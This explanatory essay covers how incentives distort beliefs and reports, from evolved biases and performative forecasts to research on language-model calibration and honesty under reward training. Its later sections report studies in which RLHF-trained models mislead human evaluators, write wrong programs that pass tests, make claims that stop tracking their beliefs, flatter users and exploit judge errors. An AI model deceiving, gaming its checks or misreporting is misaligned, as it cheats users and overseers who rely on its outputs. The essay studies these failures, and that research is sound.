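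They also calculate how strong a belief has to be before a person should act on it. If missing the event is z times as harmful as a false alarm, and people reliably choose the better option, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + z). This threshold falls from 50% to 25% as z goes from 1 to 3, and only another 23 points as z goes from 3 to 50. Modest differences in harm can therefore produce very lopsided behavior without any error in belief. If both harms rise in proportion, the threshold stays the same but better evidence becomes more valuable. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* similarly finds that the best bias depends on the difference between the harms of the two errors, while the best investment in telling the cases apart depends on their sum.

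Experiments give clearer evidence that error penalties affect choices than that distorted beliefs do. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found that people made one error more often when the other carried a larger penalty. They also tried to activate a supposed evolved bias toward seeing living agents behind ambiguous events, but this had no detectable effect on choices. In their model, a bias in how people interpret evidence usually just slows learning, and beliefs consistently move away from the truth only if the bias is strong.

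### Misbeliefs that survive the objection

In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favored for their own sake. They excluded cautious policies, such as looking both ways before crossing a road that is almost certainly empty. They also excluded side effects of useful systems, such as the placebo effect. A placebo may work because the body holds back its defenses until help seems to be on the way. That response evolved because signs of help were usually accurate, but a sugar pill can trigger it too.

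After considering delusions, religious belief and self-deception, they accepted only positive illusions, meaning unrealistically favorable views of oneself, one's family or one's prospects. One of their main examples is a study of gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the 1980s, when few patients lived long. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age, symptoms and reported health.

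If optimism caused the difference, it probably did so by reducing the body's response to stress, so the belief changed the outcome directly. A patient with accurate beliefs could not get this benefit by choosing different actions. But the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and men who were declining in ways the study didn't measure may have become more accepting of death. McKay and Dennett also note that falsity itself brings no benefit, because the same hopeful belief would help a patient whose prospects really were good.

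### Overconfidence in contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each incurs a cost c, and the stronger one wins. Each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's strength by ε, and claims the resource only if it thinks it is the stronger. An overconfident individual also overestimates its own strength. The outcome of evolution depends on r/c, the resource's value relative to the cost of a fight.

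| r/c | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident by ε |
| 1/3 to 3/2 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident, or everyone unbiased if ε is small |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident by ε, or in some cases a mix of unbiased and very underconfident |

The figure of 3/2 comes from the close cases. Suppose everyone else is overconfident by ε, and a rival looks exactly as strong as you. Since your reading is off by ε, you are really weaker or stronger by that amount, with equal chance. If you are weaker, the rival always claims, and you lose c. If you are stronger, the rival claims half the time, so you get r − c or r. The average payoff from claiming is

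½(−c) + ¼(r − c) + ¼r = r/2 − ¾c

which is positive when r/c is above 3/2. In such cases it pays to claim a resource without being the likely winner, partly because the rival may not show up. The rule "claim only if you think you are stronger" ignores this, and overconfidence compensates. An individual with accurate beliefs who calculated the expected payoff would make the same claims. Johnson and Fowler accept this, and suggest that evolution may have produced the bias because it is simpler than the calculation.

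The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the errors follow a bell curve instead of always being the same size, overconfidence evolves when r/c is above about 0.7, and unbiased individuals are stable at only one value of r/c. If a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold falls to about 0.45.

*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues) argues that explanations of this kind pay too little attention to the difference between biased cognition, which can be optimal, and biased outcomes, which are not. Johnson and Fowler's model also leaves out bluffing, or deceiving a rival while keeping an accurate belief, because rivals in the model can't see how confident anyone is. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) allowed both. Bluffing tended to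 evolve further than overconfidence, which could harm the overconfident individual.

### Optimism in learning

Optimism can help a learner that explores too little. Suppose a diner eats each day at a restaurant worth 0.5 points. A new restaurant is equally likely to be worth 0.8 on every visit or 0.1 on every visit, so its expected value is 0.45. A diner who knows this, but always picks the restaurant with the higher expected value today, never tries the new one and earns 50 points in 100 days. A diner who wrongly expects 0.6 tries it once and then always eats at the better restaurant, earning 64.8 points on average.

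The optimist does better because the other diner doesn't think past today. An accurate diner who planned ahead would also try the new restaurant, because one visit risks 0.4 points once and might gain 0.3 every day afterward. A learning algorithm can get the same benefit while keeping its estimates accurate, by adding a bonus for rarely tried options when it chooses.

Optimism can also come from the way a learner updates. The value estimate described at the start moves a fraction a of the way toward each reward. Suppose it instead uses a fraction a₊ after pleasant surprises and a smaller fraction a₋ after disappointments. If an option pays one point with probability p and nothing otherwise, the estimate settles on average where the upward and downward steps balance:

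V = a₊p / [a₊p + a₋(1 − p)]

With equal fractions this is p. If a₊ is four times a₋, every estimate is too high, but the errors aren't the same size.

| True chances of the two options | Gap between estimates, equal updating | Gap, optimistic updating | Gap, pessimistic updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Optimism widens the gap between a learner's estimates of two poor options, as pessimism does for two good ones, and a wider gap helps a learner whose choices are noisy. With a softmax that multiplies each estimate by 10, the learner picks the 20% option over the 10% option 73% of the time with accurate estimates and 87% with optimistic ones. Between the 80% and 90% options, optimism lowers the figure for the better option from 73% to 58%. With accurate estimates and a multiplier of 20, the figure is 88% for both pairs, so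 the bias helps only if the learner can't adjust its noise.

According to *Three heads are better than two*, Cazé and van der Meer proved that learners with unequal learning rates can outperform unbiased ones even in simple, unchanging bandit tasks (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs). The paper cautions that the proof concerns the long run, while actual performance also includes the period before the estimates settle.

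Optimistic updating also makes a learner seek risk. With a₊ four times a₋, the learner's estimate for a gamble that yields one point half the time settles at 0.8, so the learner prefers the gamble to a certain 0.7. Because disappointments count for less, the learner is also slow to abandon an option that has gone bad. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, people with a stronger bias of this kind did worse specifically when the better and worse options switched places. *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* adds that optimism does less harm when all the options are in view, since it raises every estimate. It does more harm when people must decide whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one, because they turn down decent offers.

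People may not have this bias. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports no consensus on its direction. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, an apparent bias toward good news was associated with lower performance, and it disappeared when the researchers let learning rates change over time. One of the two models fitted 55 participants best and the other 54, so the data didn't show which was right.

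### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) drops this assumption. One of its examples is a forecast of a bank run that depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

Suppose that if the forecast is q, the chance of a run becomes 0.3 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 60% is accurate once people have read it. But the expected Brier score works out to

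0.7 + 0.1q

which keeps rising until q is 1. The honest forecast scores 0.76. A forecast of 100% scores 0.80, although it makes the chance of a run 80%, so it is wrong by 20 points and also makes the run more likely. The Brier score is higher for events that are easier to predict, so a forecaster with influence gains by making the event more certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some situation of this kind, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme. The less influence the forecaster has, the smaller the error. If the honest forecast is 80% and each point of forecast moves the true chance by 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is 90%, which makes the true chance 82%.

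For events with two outcomes, a designer can choose a proper rule that makes the error as small as desired. But that rule must penalize the same misreport enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which would make it impractical for training. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a two-outcome model with audits.

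Another remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed while improving the forecast. For example, if each new forecast matches the chance that the last one produced, forecasts starting at 100% go to 80%, 70%, 65% and eventually 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts. Prediction markets also lead to honest forecasts when each trader is too small to move the price much. Training by reward on live outcomes instead credits a forecast for its effect on the event, so it would favor a component that reports 100%, whether or not that component represents the true chance as 80%.

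Beliefs can also collectively determine the truth. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a betting market in which an event's probability equals the average of everyone's beliefs about it. If people live forever and learn from past outcomes, they nearly all agree after about 75 rounds, but on a different probability each time the simulation runs. If newcomers with random opinions keep replacing some of them, disagreement never ends. The market price differs from the true probability because it weights beliefs by wealth instead of counting everyone equally. Lucky bold bettors become very rich, and the market doesn't favor accurate traders.

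### Wrong models that fit the evidence

A false belief that earns more than a true one must also survive learning, which it can do by correctly predicting everything its holder sees. A standard model of two competing firms shows how. Both make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both firms know this, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

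Suppose one firm believes that an extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and works out the rest of its model from the prices it observes. It expands to 6 units, and its accurate rival does best by cutting back to 3. Total output is then 9, and the price is 3. The mistaken firm concludes that the price is 7.5 minus half of total output, which matches the price it observes. Nothing it observes contradicts its model, and it earns 18 while its rival earns 9.

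A firm with accurate beliefs could also earn 18 if it could commit to making 6 units. Without that commitment, it would be tempted to cut back to 4.5 once the rival was making 3, and the rival would then expand again. The false belief substitutes for commitment, and it works only because the rival responds to it.

If firms copy whichever model earns more, the mistaken one spreads, because it does better against either kind of rival. Against a mistaken rival, for example, a mistaken firm earns about 11.5 and an accurate firm earns 9. Once both firms hold the mistaken model, each earns about 11.5, down from 16 when both were accurate.

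The mistaken firm can keep its wrong model only while output stays steady. If the accurate rival closed for a month while the mistaken firm kept making 6 units, the price would rise to 6, but the wrong model would predict 4.5.

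## What does training on reward do to the calibration of language models?

The stages of training a language model don't all favor accurate probabilities. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, they have it imitate good responses and then reinforce responses that score well with a reward model or an automatic checker. Base models are usually well calibrated. Rewarding a model only for correct answers tends to make it overconfident. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward largely fixes this overconfidence on the kind of question used in training, but less reliably on other kinds.

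### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 45 of them right, and is 50% confident on another 40 and gets 20 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

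This number can be misleading. A model that is right 62% of the time and always gives 62% confidence has an error of zero, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust. Gaps between confidence and accuracy can also cancel within a bin. If a model gives 81% confidence on questions it gets right 89% of the time, and 89% confidence on equally many questions it gets right 81% of the time, the error for a bin from 80% to 90% is zero.

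Calibration error also depends on accuracy. If a model always claims 100% confidence, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, so the error falls as the model learns to answer more questions correctly.

Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

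"Confidence" can mean different things. Some researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number, some read the probabilities it gives to its answer, and others sample many answers and count how often they agree. A model may be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

### Why prediction favors calibration

Pretraining minimizes the sum of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the log score with its sign reversed. The log probabilities of an answer's tokens add up to the log probability of the whole answer, so the score applies to complete answers as well as to single tokens.

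*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how pretraining could produce calibrated answers even though nobody trains for them. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability to 60% would improve the average log score by about 0.023. Pretraining should find improvements this simple. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

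To make such an adjustment, the model has to change the probability of its first token. It must therefore be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. This leads to three predictions: base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, they may not be when they reason at length first, and training that doesn't use a proper score can break calibration.

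Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, so a model can be well calibrated even if it answers few questions correctly.

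Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On a set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict the spread of each model's answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were better calibrated.

Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements and can require them. A model with no information about someone's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1/365, but nearly every date it writes will be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a lower bound on such errors: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know,"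 but its log score would get worse because the training text contains dates in those places.

### What changed after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence. On a sample of multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test, the probability the base model gave to an answer generally matched how often answers given that probability were right. Post-training made the match significantly worse. The model doesn't seem to have lost knowledge, since the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on a set of multiple-choice exams. Post-training also made GPT-4 more truthful in one respect, greatly improving its performance on questions designed to attract popular misconceptions.

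In a 2023 paper quoted in a comment on the forum post *are language models good at making predictions*, GPT-4's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for human forecasters. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Another commenter, Gwern, noticed that GPT-4's forecasts clustered around 60% and suspected that tuning had made the model noncommittal. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results don't show how language models compare with human forecasters today.

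"Post-training" covers several methods, which may affect calibration differently. Training a model to imitate good responses still uses the log score. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version also trained by imitation, and a version then trained further with direct preference optimization, which uses people's choices between pairs of responses. The version trained with direct preference optimization was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. Across the wider set of tests, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

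Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 models using three measures of confidence. The post-trained versions had lower calibration error on all three at every size tested. They were also better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so higher accuracy alone doesn't readily explain the result. The effect of post-training probably depends on the method and on how researchers measure confidence.

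Where post-training does harm calibration, the damage may be fairly easy to undo. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) rescales a post-trained model's confidence using a base model as the reference and no labeled answers. This cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% when the reference was a 12-billion-parameter base model from Google. It also cut the error on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained by imitation and direct preference optimization. The method worked better when the base model was better calibrated.

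### Does grading cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive post-training because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They expect such guessing to continue as long as developers choose models by their scores on tests graded this way, even if a few separate tests penalize false statements.

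"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses mathematics and a survey of benchmarks to argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess. It includes no experiment that trains models under different grading schemes and compares how often they guess. The survey shows that right-or-wrong grading is common, but it can't show how much of the guessing this grading causes.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents competing explanations alongside this one. One is that errors are unavoidable because no computable model can match every computable truth. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. That seems right, though such a program would be much less useful than a language model. Another explanation is that models err because human raters tend to prefer responses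 that agree with them. This is compatible with Kalai's account, since in both cases the model produces what earns a high score.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is simplified. It sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know," but a biography can contain one false detail or many, and a response can convey doubt through an omitted date or a question. They also accept that preference training has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

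### Changing only the reward

Experiments that change the reward while keeping the model and questions fixed are a more direct test. Damani and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. One version earned a point for each correct answer. The other earned the same point but also stated its confidence, and it lost the squared difference between that confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The section on scoring rules gives the mathematics of this second reward.

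One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that some doubt was justified. They trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested each model on questions like those it had trained on and on five or six unfamiliar sets.

| Training questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on unfamiliar sets | Calibration error on unfamiliar sets |
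|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

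The base model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, unlike the sampled answers that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. On HotpotQA, rewarding correctness alone reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed 100% confidence would have the same error of 0.37. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

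The harm is clearer on unfamiliar questions. Accuracy on them hardly changed after training on HotpotQA, so the model's greater confidence raised its calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. The researchers asked this version for its confidence only during testing, so the reward never acted on the stated number, and the overconfidence must have been a side effect of other changes in the model.

Adding a squared-error penalty to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. It did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC rose to 0.69, and the average squared error was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 that a model with the same accuracy would get by always giving 62% confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100%.

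Damani and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When they asked the correctness-only model to do this, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the squared error to skip this step, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the benefit on HotpotQA therefore came from the reward. A separate model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers did nearly as well, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, but this approach requires running a second large model.

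### A log score with the answer held fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score as a reward without rewarding deliberate nonsense. The model first answers a question, and training treats that answer as fixed. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number earns a reward. The researchers describe the task as a betting game in which high confidence is a large bet. They also cap the penalty for being certain and wrong.

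They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on trivia questions, and then tested it without further training on medical and common-sense questions.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| Medicine | 50.7% → 51.6% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Common sense | 68.6% → 71.6% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

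Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. Afterward it used much more of the scale. Its accuracy on trivia stayed the same, as one would expect when the reward is not applied to the answers.

One measure isn't enough to judge a model's confidence. On the common-sense questions, calibration error didn't improve, but the model became better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. That would help a user who wanted to check only the least certain answers, but not one who took the percentages literally.

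The same training reduced the calibration error on trivia from 0.36 to 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, but neither got as close to zero as Llama did. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. A small probe trained to predict from Llama's internal activity whether its answers were correct had an error of 0.019, slightly lower than that of the model's own statements. This fits a suggestion in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) that calibration training mainly sharpens a signal the model already has.

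### When the reward model prefers confidence

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers use a reward model trained on human preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models give higher scores to confident responses. They paired identical responses, adding a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether or not people had liked the response. With such a reward model, stating high confidence increases a language model's reward on every question.

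The researchers then trained versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 general prompts and tested them on six question sets, including mathematics, science and common sense. They report that ordinary training with a reward model worsened calibration. But their table shows that Llama's calibration error was lower after training in nine of twelve comparisons.

Changes in accuracy probably explain most of this discrepancy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On common-sense questions answered directly, training raised accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and lowered calibration error from 20.8% to 17.3%, so their sum rose from 92.6% to 93.7%. The sum rose in all twelve comparisons, which suggests that Llama became slightly more confident each time, while its accuracy usually rose by more.

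Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has the reward model score the bare response. If that score is r and the running average of recent scores is m, the final reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

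Suppose the average is 1. A response that scores 2 gets a final reward of 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it stated 0.1. For a response that scores 0, the rewards are −0.8 and 0.8.

On the common-sense questions, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.121, and the formula lowered it to 0.046. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. But the AUROC was 0.58 with ordinary training, 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the formula, so the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence seems to have fallen toward its overall accuracy.

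The formula is also not a proper scoring rule, because the reward for any given response is linear in s, like the payoff that favored exaggeration. A model does best by stating complete confidence when it expects to score above the average and no confidence when it expects to score below it. Longer or stronger training on this reward could therefore bring exaggerated confidence back.

Similar problems arise when one language model grades another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that such judges are often badly overconfident and that the order of the options can change their verdicts. It proposes calibrating the reward, so that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are correct, and keeping it calibrated as the model being trained changes. Otherwise a response that exploits the judge's errors can get a higher reward than a better response, just as a program can by passing a faulty test.

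### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Studies from 2026 still find that reinforcement learning with checkable answers produces overconfident models. They disagree about whether one reward can fix this without making the answers worse. Damani and colleagues proved that their combined reward favors both accuracy and calibration. But Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the two aims conflict during training, because the change that most improves accuracy can differ from the one that most improves calibration.

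Both can be true, since the proof is about the best possible model and the conflict is about the training that leads to it. The combined reward could cause such a conflict because it gives relatively little incentive to improve on questions where the model's confidence is low. At a stated confidence of q, a correct answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. Finding the correct answer therefore gains only 0.2 points when the model honestly reports 10% confidence, compared with 1.8 points when it reports 90%. In Damani's experiments, the loss of accuracy on the trained tasks was at most one percentage point.

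Ma and colleagues separate the two objectives, and report the same accuracy as ordinary training and better calibration than the other methods they tested. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead adds an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns to state suitable confidences for both right and wrong answers, but learns to copy the reasoning only of right ones. This improved calibration under five reinforcement learning methods without reducing accuracy on the task. But when Damani and colleagues added a simpler imitation stage before training on mathematics, calibration improved while accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

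Another difficulty is that a model has to write its confidence as text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way end up using only a handful of numbers, and that the randomness in which number they write makes the reward noisy. The paper's method instead reads the confidence from the probabilities of two special tokens and fits it directly to whether the answer was right. Reward then selects for correct answers, while calibration comes mainly from fitting predictions to outcomes, as in pretraining.

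## Does reward change what a model believes or only what it says?

A model that claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time may have a poor estimate of its chances, or it may have a good estimate but have learned to report a higher number. Raters who see only the answer can't favor one case over the other, because the answer is the same in both. Researchers trying to repair the model may be able to read a good estimate from the network or train the model to report it, but if the estimate itself is distorted, there may be no accurate one to recover.

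### Telling a false report from a false belief

Researchers can change the incentives in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first elicit a model's belief and then pressure the model to contradict it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes some of the benchmark's more than 1,500 test cases as giving the model a fact privately and encouraging it to tell the user something else. If the model does so, ignorance can't explain the falsehood. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest.

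The belief that the model states without pressure is also an output, however. If reward had taught a model to repeat a falsehood in every setting, its answers would agree and it would pass. Pressure can also carry information. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and a user with a relevant doctorate says B. If such users are right 80% of the time, the probability of B rises to

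(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

so an honest model should switch to B.

Probes of a model's internal activity don't rely on its answers, but they learn whatever separates their training examples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that after five models were fine-tuned to imitate wrong answers, probes separated honest from dishonest conditions much better than before. The paper cautions that the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning instead of honesty.

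A probe may also work on one kind of falsehood and miss another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any of these worked well on the others. But the probes did barely better than chance at detecting cases where the model had changed its answer to match a user's (AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Ying and colleagues call these cases sycophantic lying, but the users claimed expertise, in one example a doctorate in mathematics, so the model may sometimes have come to think the user was right. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect the changed answers, which shows that the network distinguishes them, but not whether it represents them as false.

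A third method compares a model's statements with its choices, as in the experiments on medical decisions described earlier. A mismatch can reveal a distorted report, but it can also arise because one kind of error is worse than another. A doctor may reasonably treat a patient who is probably healthy if missing the disease would do more harm than unnecessary treatment. Statements and choices will also match if training has rewarded the same falsehood in both.

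### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' beliefs with their claims before and after training on human feedback. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth. In the main experiment, a language model acts as a shopping assistant for a customer who wants a certain feature, such as 5G support. The assistant has private information that shows the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or leaves the question open. Training rewarded the model for customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

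| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's belief p, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the statement being true. They recorded its claim y as 1 if it called the statement true and 0 if it called it false. Their bullshit index is

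1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is 1 if claims have no correlation with beliefs. It is near 0 if claims closely follow beliefs, or if they consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would. Training on human feedback raised the index by 0.285.

The index can also rise when a model lowers its threshold for calling a statement true. Suppose a model gives ten statements probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If it calls true only those at 50% or above, its index is 0.13. If it calls all of them true except the one at 0%, its index is 0.48, although its beliefs still determine every claim. Part of the measured rise may therefore reflect such a change in threshold.

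Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it. The experiment's design supports this, since the relevant facts were in the prompt and the model could still use them in its multiple-choice answers. But those answers are themselves outputs, and the experiment can't show how similar training would affect facts that a model has to recall from its own parameters.

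Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement, so a probe that checked whether each sentence was true would miss them. An assistant might truthfully say that a fund has had strong returns and leave out its high risks. After training, this was the most harmful of the four kinds of bullshit that the researchers measured, and the associated loss to the customer had risen from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale.

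### What raters reward

Human ratings can also favor answers whose errors are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, now several generations old, on reading comprehension and programming. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Their approval rose, but correctness barely improved in any of the three versions of the experiment.

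| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming reward imitated evaluators, who usually checked a program with a few simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaws in the original rewards seem to have caused the problem.

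These results don't show that the models internally distinguished their wrong answers from their right ones. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, it did little better than guessing. The models may have represented their errors in a way the probe missed, or they may not have represented them as errors. A component that adds impressive evidence to every answer would gain approval without any information about which answers were false.

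Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view, can arise in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from raters' preferences to the reward and then to the model. As described earlier, the best policy under the usual penalty λ multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ). If every response that agrees with the user's error scores r₁ and every correction scores r₀, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

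exp[(r₁ − r₀)/λ]

Suppose agreement scores 0.5 more than correction and λ is 0.25. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that initially agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing 65% of the time, while one that initially agreed 1% of the time reaches only 7%. So a model already confident enough to resist users' errors changes less. For scores that vary among agreeing responses and among corrections, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/λ) among the starting model's responses. If λ is small, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to make agreement more common.

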